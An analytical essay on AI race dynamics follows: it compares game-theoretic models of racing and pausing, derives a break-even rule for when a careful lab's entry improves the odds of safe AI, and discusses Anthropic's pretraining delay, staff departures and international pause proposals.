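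Self-interest might even lead to a halt, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Its model has two countries, each of which either pauses, with complete safety, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. A safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Suppose the countries are equal, and that racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If W is 0.3, pausing together is worth 0.85 to each country and racing alone is worth 0.81, so neither has a reason to race. If W is 0.8, pausing together is worth 0.60 and racing alone is worth 0.66, so both have a reason to race. The countries in this example must choose between a 15% risk and none, whereas teams in the 2013 model could reduce their safety by small amounts.

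*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because a player who expects the same catastrophe whoever wins gains no protection by letting the other side win.

These models differ on whether people will race, but in several of them much of the danger comes from the gap between winning and losing. Reducing that gap can benefit everyone. With five teams, no information and a µ of 2, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the level of safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and raises the average team's payoff from 0.08 to 0.48. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines one way to reduce the gap, in which companies promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. A small lab could sign such a promise cheaply, but it would do little good unless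 the likely winners signed too.

### A break-even rule

A forecaster can compare the benefit and harm of one lab's entry without a full model of the race. Let s be the chance that the first advanced AI is safe if the careful lab stays out. If the lab enters, it is first with probability w, and its AI is then safe with probability c. Its entry also makes the other developers hurry, which lowers their chance of safety by d. The overall chance of a safe outcome is

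w × c + (1 − w) × (s − d)

This is greater than s only if

w(c − s + d) > d

Suppose the careful lab's AI would be safe 80% of the time and other developers' AI 50% of the time, but the lab's entry lowers the others' figure by one percentage point. Then entry makes a safe outcome more likely only if w, the lab's chance of being first, exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2%. The table shows how this threshold changes if entry does more or less harm, or if the lab's AI is less likely to be safe than the lab hopes.

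| Harm to the others' safety (d) | Lab's AI is safe 80% of the time | Lab's AI is safe 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| 1 percentage point | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 percentage points | 14% | 33% |

If SSI has a 1% chance of being first, and the 80% and 50% estimates are right, its entry helps as long as it lowers the others' chance of safety by less than 0.3 percentage points. Suppose each extra month of preparation raises that chance by half a point. SSI then does net harm if it makes the others finish more than about 18 days sooner. SSI has released nothing that its rivals had to respond to, which suggests a small effect. But its early fundraising may have encouraged investors to back other new labs, some of which are much less interested in safety.

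The limit is far stricter for an organisation with a one in a million chance of being first, which must not lower the others' safety by more than 0.3 in a million. In practice, such an organisation has to justify itself by its influence on other developers. If that influence makes them safer, d is negative, and a lab at least as safe as they are does good by entering, however unlikely it is to win.

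The right value for c is P(safe | first), not how safe the lab is today. It also matters which lab it would beat. If SSI mostly beat another lab whose AI would have been safe 80% of the time, its wins would not make a safe outcome more likely, even if the average developer's figure were 50%.

A version of the same rule can also apply to a large company deciding whether to stop. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong user argued that stopping alone is a bad choice for Anthropic if the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and only about 60% when a rival does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, its presence could lower a rival's chance of a good outcome by up to ten percentage points and still do more good than harm. This argument is much stronger for Anthropic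 than for a small lab because of Anthropic's size.

The 80% figure is the weak part. Another commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of doom under 1% if his company got there first. People at OpenAI could put their own lab at 80% and Anthropic at 60%, and by the same rule they should continue too. A lab's own estimate of c − s therefore deserves about as much trust as a founder's estimate of success. If outsiders can't tell which lab is safer, c − s is close to zero, and any harm from entry outweighs the benefit unless the lab is very likely to win.

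### What did Anthropic's delay change?

Some companies now say they want to slow down without leaving the race. Amodei called for this in September 2026. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company planned to use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that define it) from theft and to improve alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

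Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported him saying that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that people can build AI safely.

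The delay probably changes the date of dangerous AI very little. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

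Another of Amodei's proposals would do more. He wants a law that stops companies from using a much stronger new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The AI Futures Project estimates these median delays, if companies follow the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
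|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rest on one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

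Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company set both the original date and the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that it did delay something. The same article mentions that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei thought the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. This is better evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for caution than the pretraining delay, which, if the forecasters are right, reduced its chance of being first very little.

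OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes compared with people, in a post quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). They also discussed OpenAI's pause in training earlier that year. Reece thinks Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how intelligent it becomes.

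### Should careful people leave?

Yoshua Bengio argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that staff who put safety first should leave these companies. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, since their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has a stake in this, because his non-profit, LawZero, needs researchers and he invites readers to join this kind of work.

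Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff members still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one. He also considered the risk from present models low. His decision to stay makes sense if his work improves a system that the company would build without him, but it doesn't answer Coxon's main question of why the company should build it at all.

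Others have stayed and asked governments to change the rules. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They are in a good position to know this, and by signing they also admitted that good intentions inside one lab are not enough.

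The effect of leaving depends on the job. Coxon trained new models, so his departure probably slowed Anthropic a little, at least until it replaced him. Joe Benton worked on its safety team, so his move to METR, an outside evaluator, could make Anthropic's models less safe. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, which is a reason to apply pressure from an organisation that works across all of them.

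Suppose one lab has a 30% chance of being first, and a safety researcher there would raise the chance that its AI is safe by 0.01 percentage points. Staying would then raise the chance that the first AI is safe by 0.003 points. If the same person could work at an evaluator and raise the chance for every lab's AI by 0.005 points, moving would do more good, even though the effect on each lab is half as large. Bengio's advice is therefore strongest for people who make models more capable, and for safety researchers who can find useful work outside the labs. It is weakest for a safety researcher who has no better option and whose replacement would care less about safety.

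### Refusing to race

Many critics of careful entrants reject the choice between winning the race and letting someone worse win it. Bengio wrote that the United States, China and all of the companies are unready to build advanced AI safely. If he is right, c and s are both low, which changes the break-even probability. With a 10% chance of safety for the careful lab, 5% for the others, and a harm of one percentage point, the lab needs a 17% chance of being first before its entry helps, and even then the outcome would almost certainly be a disaster.

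The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the race to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In his comparison, Amodei proposes slowing to 50, but the driver should stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison is persuasive if the danger depends mostly on reaching a certain level of capability, but less so if people can learn how to make AI safe along the way, because slowing down then gives them more time to learn.

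Racing may also make other routes to safety less likely to succeed. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time for alignment, take resources from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. A forecaster can include these harms in the break-even rule. Suppose a lab's entry makes an international agreement two percentage points less likely, and an agreement would raise the chance of safety by 40 points. The lost chance of an agreement then adds 0.8 points to the harm from entering. If that harm was previously one point, the chance of being first that the lab needs to break even rises from 3.2% to 5.7%.

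The AI Futures Project wants such an agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's proposal that the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures to catch cheating. Lifland would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

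ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the usual objection that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone, because Chinese companies gain so much from following closely behind American ones. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the gap might shrink by much less than the length of the delay. A limit on American computing power would still reduce the American lead.

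Politics may be a greater obstacle than technology. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September, but President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reported. That makes an early agreement unlikely, which gives some support to keeping a careful lab near the front in case there isn't one. It gives less support to founding another small lab, because a lab with a 1% chance of being first can do little if the race goes badly and might do as much good by helping to make an agreement possible.
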